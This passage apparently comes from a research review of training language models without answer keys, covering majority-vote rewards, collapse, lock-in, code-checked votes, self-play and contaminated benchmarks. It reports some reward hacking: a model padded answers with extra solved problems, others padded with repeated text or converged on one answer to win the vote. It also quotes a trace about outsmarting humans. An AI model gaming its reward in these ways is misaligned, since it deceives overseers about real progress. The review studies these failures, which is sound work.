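Training on such a reward produces sharpening, which a short calculation can demonstrate. The formula for ideal training on checked answers also applies when votes supply the reward. Write $\pi(a)$ for the probability of answer $a$ to a single question. Where reward minus penalty is highest, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so $r(a)-\beta\log\big(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big)$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

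$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and then rescales the results. For example, a model might give the wrong answer A with probability 0.45, the right answer B with probability 0.35 and another wrong answer C with probability 0.20. With $\beta=0.5$, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by $e^2\approx7.39$. If A wins the vote, as it almost always will in a large group, its weight becomes 3.33 and the total becomes 3.88.

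| Answer | Before training | Majority answer rewarded | True answer rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| B (right) | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| C (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The same procedure nearly eliminates the right answer in one column and makes it dominant in the other. If the developer then used the trained model as the new reference and repeated the process with votes, A would reach 0.98 and B would drop to about 0.01.

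A confidence reward shifts the probabilities in the same direction, but more gradually. If the reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability in a frozen copy of the original model, the formula raises each old probability to the power $1+1/\beta$, which is 3 in this example. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.64 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.06 for C.

He et al. show mathematically that the agreement and confidence rewards they study all make a model more likely to give the answers it initially preferred. This helps when the model's favourite answer is usually right. If the favourite is right on 70% of questions but the model gives it only some of the time, always giving it raises the accuracy of a single response to 70%. On this account, accuracy can't go any higher, because the model still gets the other 30% of questions wrong.

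### How wrong votes can cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this account is wrong to treat each question separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, with majority votes and then tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which were almost entirely absent from its training set. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately couldn't do this, so something it learned from other questions must have carried over.

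Their explanation is that the other questions in a batch can outweigh a wrong label. Each question contributes a gradient, a list of small proposed changes to every parameter, and the optimiser adds the gradients together and takes one step. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still pointed towards a higher true reward on 82% of them.

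To say when this works, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from votes with the update that true answers would give on the same responses:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-s)\,G_{\text{true}}+E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $s$ is the part of the correct step that voting fails to deliver. The misdirection $E_\perp$ is the part of the actual step at right angles to the correct one. Shrinkage only slows training, like a lower learning rate, but misdirection changes the direction in which the model moves. The size of the misdirection relative to the correct step is $R=\|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{true}}\|$.

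Their Proposition 2 follows from the way arrows add. The sum of $m$ arrows of typical length $\ell$ has squared length $m\ell^2\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)$, where $\rho$ is the average alignment between pairs, equal to 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. A hundred unrelated arrows of length 1 therefore have a sum of length about 10, while a hundred identical ones have a sum of length 100. Suppose a batch has $B$ questions and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them have a wrong majority answer. Applying the rule to the $\varepsilon B$ errors and to the $B$ correct gradients, then dividing, gives

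$$R^2=\varepsilon\,k^2\;\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $\rho_e$ is the alignment among the errors, $\rho_g$ is the alignment among the correct gradients, and $k$ is the typical length of an error relative to a correct gradient. For illustration, let half the majority answers be wrong, let $k=1$, and let $\rho_g=0.02$, which is close to the value the researchers measured on questions with a right majority:

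| Alignment among errors | $R$, 256 questions | $R$, 2,560 questions | Limit for huge batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\rho_e=0$) | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Same as the correct gradients ($\rho_e=0.02$) | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Errors that point in unrelated directions shrink as the batch grows, even though half the labels are wrong, but no batch is large enough to remove errors that share a direction. An alignment of just 0.02 between errors is enough to keep them from averaging out, because it adds up over hundreds of questions.

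### Gradient measurements and their limits

To test whether real voting errors are unrelated, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of every response for five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Even updates computed from true answers differed when they came from different questions, with a cosine between 0.37 and 0.84 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The vote update on one half of the questions matched the true update on the other half almost as well. After correcting for chance differences between the halves, the researchers estimated the cosine between the vote and true updates at 1.00 to 1.01 for all five models (sampling error can push an estimate above 1). The intervals for the two Llama models ran from about 0.92 to 1.07, so a modest difference is still possible.

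They also damaged the true rewards deliberately, in two ways. In one test they flipped rewards at random. If each reward $r$ of 0 or 1 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon$. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant, so the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected step is 40% as long but still correct. In the other test they flipped about the same number of rewards by a rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the corrected cosines with the true update were:

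| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the rule-based errors turned the update slightly away from the truth, while random errors did not change its direction. Rewards that favour one kind of response on every question also did worse than votes. A self-certainty reward reached 0.90 on this model, or 0.97 after the researchers controlled for length. On the Llama models it reached only 0.76 to 0.79, even with that control. An off-the-shelf learned reward model reached 0.98, closer to the truth on these mathematics problems than the model's own confidence.

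The comparison excludes questions on which every response was right or every response was wrong, which made up 92 of the 256 in Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch. When every response is wrong, training on the true answers produces no update, so there is no correct direction to compare with, but a vote can still reinforce one of the wrong answers. When the researchers put the excluded questions back, the estimated long-run direction hardly changed, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Errors on the questions a model always fails may well cancel out too, but there is more error to cancel.

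Updates from two reward signals can also agree closely at each step and still produce different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with votes and once with true answers, on the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, single-response accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by similar amounts, 24 and 26 percentage points. But the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Voting had mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more often, as the sharpening theory predicts, while training with true answers corrected many more of its most common answers.

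Doubling the batch did not close the gap, so misdirection within single steps probably isn't the cause. The errors from different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true gradients. As a result, they built up a little faster than chance over the nine steps measured. The training runs lasted only 26 steps and used a single base model from the Qwen family, which is known to improve even under rewards unrelated to correctness. The result is good evidence about early training on varied mathematics problems, but weak evidence about longer training.

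### How many questions can collapse together

In longer label-free runs, He and colleagues observed that the model's agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell, and that this happened with 512 or more training problems but not with 128 or fewer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the role of size. In his simplified model every question has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the log-odds of answering plus to question $i$ are

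$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only question $i$. The parameter $v$ moves all the answers the same way, as a general preference for short answers or for a particular number might, and $\lambda$ is the strength of that shared influence. If $p$ is the probability of plus and the model votes with three samples, the average push from the majority-vote reward is

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

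This is positive when plus is the favourite and negative when minus is. Its size grows as the favourite's probability rises above 50%, peaks at about 79%, and then declines because a nearly certain model can't become much more certain.

Suppose half the questions lean towards plus and half towards minus, so that their pushes on $v$ cancel, and $v$ then drifts slightly towards plus by chance. The model becomes more confident on the questions leaning towards plus and less confident on those leaning towards minus. While the favourite answers are below 79% probability, more confidence makes a question's push stronger, so the plus questions outweigh the minus questions and $v$ drifts further. Once the favourites have passed 79%, more confidence makes the push weaker, and $v$ drifts back.

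Collapse is therefore a race. Each question's own parameter moves only when that question comes up, so with $N$ questions it receives a share of $1/N$ of the training. The shared parameter can move at every step. More questions take longer to become confident, which gives the shared drift more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of questions:

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F_{\max}/F(a)\big]}$$

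Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance drift, $F_{\max}$ is the peak push of about 0.096, and $F(a)$ is the push at the model's initial confidence. The numerator was about 2.6 in simulations. With $\lambda=0.1$ and favourites that start at 62%, the formula gives a threshold of about 510 questions, close to the simulated threshold of 536. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% below the threshold, but above it every question ended with the same answer, the self-assigned reward reached 0.999 and accuracy fell to 50%.

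Sharing parameters can also protect a model from collapse. If becoming confident on one question makes the model more confident in its different answers to other questions, the undecided period ends sooner. In Ding's equations, strong enough sharing of this kind prevents collapse however many questions there are.

Ding tested the idea on a small transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. He built one version that ran on the digits in both orders and subtracted the results, so that a general preference for one answer cancelled out. This version never collapsed, but it did when he added a shared bias back. That is strong evidence for the mechanism in this small network. The theory was worse at predicting individual cases. One network that was safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, and the forecasts were right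 no more often than if they had predicted collapse every time.

One attempted fix rewarded an even mix of plus and minus answers. This kept the answers balanced, but the network settled on an arbitrary rule and its accuracy still fell to chance. Checking that a model gives varied answers would therefore miss some collapses. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and his threshold of several hundred questions resembles the one He and colleagues observed partly because of the parameters he chose.

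### How an early lead becomes permanent

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, ask which answer a question ends up with when two answers start out almost level. In any one group of samples, the second-placed answer may win the vote by luck. The reward then makes it more likely to win the next vote, so a few early groups can settle the outcome. If each answer had its own separate parameter, the runner-up would win with probability approximately

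$$P\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap in log-probability between the two answers, $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar\sigma$ summarises the noise in the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one of their simulations the runner-up won 30% of the time, which corresponds to a fraction of about 0.52 in the brackets. Taking steps a quarter as large would double that fraction and cut the runner-up's chance to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore make the outcome less random, which is good only if the initial leader is right.

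The formula needs a correction for real networks, where answers share parameters. Votes usually lower the probability of the trailing answers, which also lowers the probability of whichever leading answer shares more parameters with them. As a result, the answer that starts ahead can be the likely loser. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training and used them in a simulation to forecast the outcome for each question. They then trained three models on 500 multiple-choice questions each, with a separate run for each question. The simple formula failed badly without the correction, but the simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. The simulation's probabilities were still sometimes overconfident or underconfident.

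For one model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so early luck could have corrected some errors, though it could equally have made right answers wrong. Lock-in seems hard to reverse, since the leading answer was not overtaken on any of the 1,792 settled questions that the researchers kept training on. Their models answered with a single letter and no reasoning trace, so it is uncertain how well the law would hold for long solutions to open-ended problems.

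### Shared errors and widespread misconceptions

Wilson and colleagues find that more questions make voting safer, while Ding finds that they make it more dangerous. The results are compatible because Wilson and colleagues vary the number of questions in a single update, while Ding varies the size of the whole training set over many passes. With more questions in an update, unrelated errors are more likely to cancel. In Ding's model, the number of questions per update hardly matters. The shared drift he describes starts as sampling noise and grows only because the results of training feed back into later training. The slight alignment that Wilson and colleagues measured between steps could be the start of a similar drift, though neither paper tests this.

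Repetition matters for the same reason. Wilson and colleagues drew about 6,700 questions from a pool of 29,000 over 26 steps, so there was little need to repeat any question. A wrong label that contributes under 1% of one update does little harm if its question appears only once. If the question appears hundreds of times, each appearance pushes the model in much the same direction, and the conditions are closer to those of the lock-in law. Fresh and varied questions should therefore make label-free training safer, provided the model's errors on them have little in common.

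A misconception breaks that condition. Suppose a model calculates the average speed of a round trip as the mean of the two speeds. For 30 km/h out and 60 km/h back, it answers 45, when the right answer is 40. Its sampled responses agree, so the vote rewards the error, and a confidence reward probably would too. On the next round trip, the speeds and the wrong answer are different, but the faulty step is the same, so the errors share a direction. A larger batch with more such questions adds to the problem. A slip in multiplication, by contrast, may occur in only one response.

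Adding votes from other models may not help, because they can make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting could not identify which one. This benchmark measures agreement between models on the same question, not gradient alignment across questions, but an error about a legal rule would presumably affect every question that depends on the rule.

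Wilson and colleagues say that true answers should have the greatest advantage over votes when misconceptions are widely shared. Their evidence is indirect, since they used a rule about response length as an artificial stand-in and never trained a model in a field full of misconceptions. Their argument is still hard to dispute, because a reward built from a model's own answers cannot contradict a belief the model applies consistently. Moral advice looks especially vulnerable to this problem. A model that always sided with the person telling the story could agree with itself on thousands of family quarrels, and majority-vote training would reinforce the habit each time.

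## Training experiments without an answer key

In 2025, several groups trained models on their own votes or confidence alone and reported gains close to those from training on correct answers. In longer runs, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Some models also improved on mathematics tests in control experiments where the reward was random, so a higher score after label-free training doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the reward.

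### Early runs with votes and confidence

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on a test's questions without the answers. They used the majority-vote reward, taking the vote over 64 responses to each question and updating the model on 32 of them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) lists results of this method for several small models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was already specialised for mathematics, rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 and from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024.

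Sharpening alone should make single responses at most about as accurate as voting was before training. With 16 votes per question, voting was 65.0% accurate on MATH-500 and 19.2% on AIME. The trained model beat that by eight points on MATH-500 but fell short of it on AIME. Something besides sharpening on each question must have helped on MATH-500. The model may have applied methods from some questions to others, or it may have learned to present its answers in the expected form.

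*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested the majority-vote reward in longer runs on ordinary training problems. At first, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose about as fast as it did when the model was trained on correct answers. Then it collapsed, because the model had learned to give the same answer to every question, and that answer always matched the majority and earned the reward.

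Xuandong Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced votes with self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence in its own answers. They used their method, Intuitor, to train Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics. Intuitor improved the model's mathematics nearly as much as training on correct answers did, and it improved programming more, although the training set contained no programming. The scores had to come from the current version of the model being trained. When a frozen copy of the starting model scored the answers instead, the trained model learned to raise its reward by adding an extra, already solved problem to its answers.

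### Accuracy that rises and then falls

These runs are hard to compare because they used different models, data and settings. He and colleagues tested five label-free rewards on one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They tuned the settings for each reward separately and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, another school competition.

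Early on, training with majority votes matched or beat training with correct answers on all three tests. Later, the rewards were right less often and test accuracy fell. He et al. varied the randomness of sampling, the number of responses per question, the size of each update and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Some settings delayed the decline, but nearly none prevented it. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

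The rewards failed in different ways. With majority votes and self-certainty as rewards, performance declined most slowly and did not collapse during the first pass. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003.

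Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes the advantage of short responses but rewards repetition. If a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 300 repeated tokens at −0.01 each raises the average to −0.13 without improving the solution. The reward for low entropy has the same flaw, and both rewards led the model to pad its responses with repeated text.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, to see whether the early gains came from correcting errors. They rewarded average log-probability. After 100 passes, when the model always chose the most probable token, its answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain.

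Yet the model went from wrong to right on two problems after training on any one of six others where the highest-rewarded response was mostly wrong. This was a favourable test, since the model had also corrected those two when it trained on them directly. The result still fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that training on some questions can correct answers to others.

### What decides when a model collapses

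He and colleagues attribute the timing mainly to the starting model, particularly how often its confident answers are right. They trained four models on the same data with the majority-vote reward. Almost all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were wrong by step 200. For a Qwen model of the same size that had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, more than 80% of the rewards stayed right throughout. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned by the Tülu 3 team improved at first and collapsed later.

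He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but the model trained on R1's traces didn't collapse in the run they report. It might have collapsed eventually. The evidence supports the weaker claim that small models usually collapse under these rewards and better starting models last longer.

They propose using this difference to test, with little compute, how much a model would gain from RLVR. The "model collapse step" is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are right. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from a full training run on correct answers. Finding the collapse steps took 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for the full runs.

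The seven values fall into two clusters, 14 to 22 steps and 112 to 195 steps, so the correlation may reflect little more than a difference between two kinds of model. He and colleagues' definition of when rewards have gone wrong also requires comparing the rewards with correct answers, so the test does need an answer key, although they say it doesn't.

### Why small sets of questions escape

He and colleagues trained on question sets of different sizes, running each for 600 steps with 32 questions per step. Only the runs on sets of 512 or more questions collapsed. At that rate, training used a set of 32 questions 600 times and the largest set, of 16,384, little more than once. Collapse therefore doesn't require much repetition, and fresh questions don't reliably prevent it. This weakens the hope that Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements gave for training on varied questions, although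 Wilson's team used larger updates, in which unrelated errors have more chance to cancel.

He and colleagues' explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few dozen questions without changing how it handles other questions. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 questions had drifted about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 also avoided collapse and raised accuracy on that test and AIME 2024.

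He and colleagues then tried a harder case, training the model on 32 questions for which its most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After step 100, none of the labels was right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. They conclude that small sets are safe. But it is unclear what the model was learning, since almost all the labels were wrong.

Training on a small set of questions can still reduce accuracy on those questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems in AIME 2025. Almost all the majority answers were wrong. The share of responses giving the most common answer approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero, presumably from a low starting point. People usually train on test questions because they want answers to them, so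 it is of limited use to them that accuracy on other questions is unharmed.

### Hard questions and votes checked with code

Majority votes become less reliable as questions get harder. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the majority answer was wrong about twice as often on the hardest MATH-500 problems as on the whole set.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO makes weak votes especially harmful. A rewarded answer gets a larger advantage the rarer it is, so training most strongly reinforces the rewarded answers with the least support. The paper proposes rewarding an answer only when it has a clear lead, and otherwise training only against answers that are probably wrong. That should reduce the damage from scattered guesses, but it can't detect an error that most responses share.

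Liao and colleagues bring in outside evidence by running code. A second small model turns the reasoning in each response into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the response's answer, the response is treated as verified and counts as more than one vote. In their best setting, it counts as five. Suppose seven of 16 responses give the wrong answer B and four give the right answer C. B would win a plain vote seven to four, but if one of the B responses and three of the C responses are verified, C wins 16 to 11.

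| Model | Test | Before training | Plain votes | Checked votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 36.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 50.4% | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 0.8% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 4.4% | 40.0% | 42.2% |

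Checked votes did better in all 15 comparisons that Liao and colleagues ran, but most of the differences were small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so even the five-point gain is only one and a half problems. The verifier judged only 73% of the Qwen2.5-Math model's responses correctly, which explains why giving verified responses extra votes worked better than discarding the rest.

Running the code catches arithmetic mistakes, but if the method is wrong, such as averaging the two speeds of a round trip to find the average speed, running the code will confirm the wrong answer.

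The benefit was much larger on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Here the verifier translated the problem into logical constraints, and a logic solver checked whether they were consistent. Training on plain votes lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training on checked votes raised it to 78.5%. A solver can test a solution against the puzzle's rules, which gives stronger evidence than repeating a calculation.

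### Models that grade their own answers

He and colleagues also tried having the model judge its own work. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 18 from 2, 5 and 8. A solution such as 8 + 2 × 5 is easier to check than to find, because checking it takes only arithmetic. After the model wrote a solution, the researchers prompted it again to judge whether the solution was right, and they used its verdict as the reward. They used a program only to measure how often the verdicts and solutions were correct.

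Two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, reached higher accuracy this way than with a confidence reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to produce wrong solutions that it judged correct. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered to above 50%, and the true success rate kept rising. Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the smaller model started above 60% and passed 80% with either of two judging prompts, while the base version learned with only one.

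He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward because checking an answer is easier than finding one and so gives new information. That seems right for Countdown, but the model is still judging its own answers, so self-verification can help only where the model can check them properly.

Where checking is difficult, collecting more verdicts from the same model may not help. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested how well models check the steps of mathematical solutions. The accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B on one set of altered test items fell from 76% to 32% when its answer was the majority of several verdicts. The paper's explanation is that voting makes a consistently wrong rule more stable. But voting alone cannot account for so large a drop, because if the majority is right on 32% of items, single verdicts from the same process can be right at most about 66% of the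 time. Some other setting must have differed too.

### A model that writes its own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed human-written questions as well as answers. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, is a single model that both proposes and solves coding tasks, while the programming language Python supplies the correct answers. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns. One round works as follows:

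1. The model sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input. The whole process started from one example, a function that returns its input unchanged.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards it if it crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer.
3. The same model receives part of the task and has to supply the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs.
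4. Python checks the solution. For a program written from examples, the check includes examples that the model hasn't seen.
5. The optimiser updates the model on both its proposals and its solutions.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r_{\text{solve}}$, the share of attempts in which the current model solves the task:

$$r_{\text{solve}}=\mathbf{1}[y=y^*],\qquad r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r_{\text{solve}}=0 \text{ or } 1\\ 1-\bar r_{\text{solve}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

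The proposer gets a reward of 0.25 for a task that the model solves in six of eight attempts, 0.75 for one that it solves in two of eight, and nothing for one that it always or never solves. The reward is highest for tasks that the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Badly formatted responses get −1, and wrong but well-formatted ones get −0.5.

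Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, trained this way, rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on average across three programming benchmarks. It also rose from 23.9% to 39.1% across six mathematics benchmarks, although it had trained only on coding tasks. Its combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best comparison model trained on human-written problems. The gain in the combined average grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for an existing method that used human-written problems.

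The average score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8% to 46.8%. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 46.7%, so training on self-made tasks improved results on these tests about as much as the company's ordinary post-training. Teaching the model to propose better tasks contributed little, since the average was still 45.4% when only the solver learned.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, independently examined the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models. The trained models were more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but the starting models did better when both had many attempts. The second difference was not statistically significant. Even with truthful rewards, much of the gain may come from giving good answers more often, rather than from solving problems the starting models could not solve.

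### How running a program differs from self-agreement

The executor can catch errors that a vote would reward. In Python, `sum(range(1, 10))` adds the numbers from 1 to 9 and returns 45, because the range stops before its upper limit. A model that counts 10 as part of the range will answer 55. If most of its responses make this mistake, a vote rewards 55, while the executor rewards any response that answers 45. If no response does, training has no correct response to reinforce, but the executor still doesn't reward 55.

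Yang and colleagues caution that tasks a model generates for itself are useful only while they remain diverse, solvable and relevant. A code executor can check whether a program runs, but not whether predicting its output is worth learning.

The executor also does not assess the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The version trained from Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced disturbing reasoning traces, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". The example they print includes the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

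One such trace shows that a model trained on self-made coding tasks can produce this kind of text, and that rewarding correct outputs doesn't reliably prevent it. It doesn't show that the training caused the text. Llama learned from a vast amount of human writing, including stories about machines outwitting people, and the starting model might produce similar sentences at the same rate. A sentence in a trace also doesn't establish that the model has a goal or would act on one. To find out whether training made such traces more common, someone would have to count them on the same prompts before and after training. Zhao and colleagues reasonably treat the example as a reason for human oversight.

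### Random rewards and remembered test questions

Most of the experiments above used Qwen models, and these turn out to be unusual. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including some that carried no information about correctness. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose under all of them:

| Reward | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
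| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Agreement with labels known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

On this model, majority-vote rewards did only about six points better than random rewards. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models generally gained little or nothing from random or wrong rewards, and sometimes got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often does this, without running the code, and is right more often when it does. During training, the share of responses containing code rose from about two-thirds to over 90%. Random rewards can have this effect because GRPO's limit on each update restricts rare tokens more than common ones. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 5% reaches it at 6%,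 but one with a probability of 90% never does, because probabilities stop at 100%. Training therefore tends to strengthen what the model already does often. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect that the model had been trained on the test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for more than half of the questions, compared with under 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newer questions, Qwen's success rate fell to about zero. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers during training improved accuracy on these problems, while random and wrong rewards did not reliably improve it.

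This is strong evidence that the published test questions were in the model's training data, so MATH-500 is a poor test of what Qwen2.5 models learn from a reward. It doesn't rule out Shao and colleagues' explanation, because the shift towards writing code occurred and may have helped the model both recall answers and work them out. On either explanation, the random reward taught the model no mathematics and only made its existing knowledge easier to bring out.

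The same doubt applies to He and colleagues' experiment, in which training on 32 questions with wrong labels still raised accuracy on other tests. It applies less to the knights-and-knaves puzzles. There, plain votes lowered accuracy and checked votes raised it by 26 points, so the content of the reward clearly mattered.

Like contamination, a low token limit can make a gain misleading. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B went from 0% to 36.4% on AIME 2024 with plain votes. They limited responses to 2,560 tokens, but Qwen3 models often write much longer reasoning traces. Many early responses probably ended before they reached an answer, so the model could have gained a great deal just by learning to finish sooner. Repeating the run with random rewards, and again with a higher token limit, would show how much of the improvement depended on the votes.

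## Measurements of reasoning after training on answers alone

Training on final answers usually makes a model more accurate, but its effect on the written reasoning varies widely. In experiments on small open models, reasoning traces came to matter more on hard mathematics problems and less on many puzzles. Late in training, some correct answers still followed flawed arguments. The usual reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, also gives no credit for expressing uncertainty.

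### Two measures of whether a trace matters

Rewarding only answers does not determine how a model reasons, so researchers have to measure how training affects its reasoning traces. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) devised two measures for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. For a trace of $T$ tokens,

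$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_k\,\|\,p_T\big)$$

where $p_k$ is that probability after the first $k$ tokens and $p_T$ is the probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are, which is 0 when they are equal. Suppose $p_T$ is 0.9. If the probability was 0.1 throughout the first half of the trace and 0.9 from then on, CIR is about 0.27 on a scale with a maximum of 1. If it was already 0.85 at the start and stayed there, CIR is about 0.004, because the model had nearly settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

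Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the final answer from the trace and show the rest to GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A trace can score 1 even if it skips steps, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

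Neither measure tests whether the argument is sound. A trace that starts from a false assumption can determine the model's answer and lead a reader to the same wrong conclusion.

### Forty puzzles and an exception for hard tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model with three billion parameters, separately on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that programs generate and grade. They chose tasks the model could sometimes solve and used 20,000 examples of each. Training raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means that cutting the trace short barely changed the model's answer.

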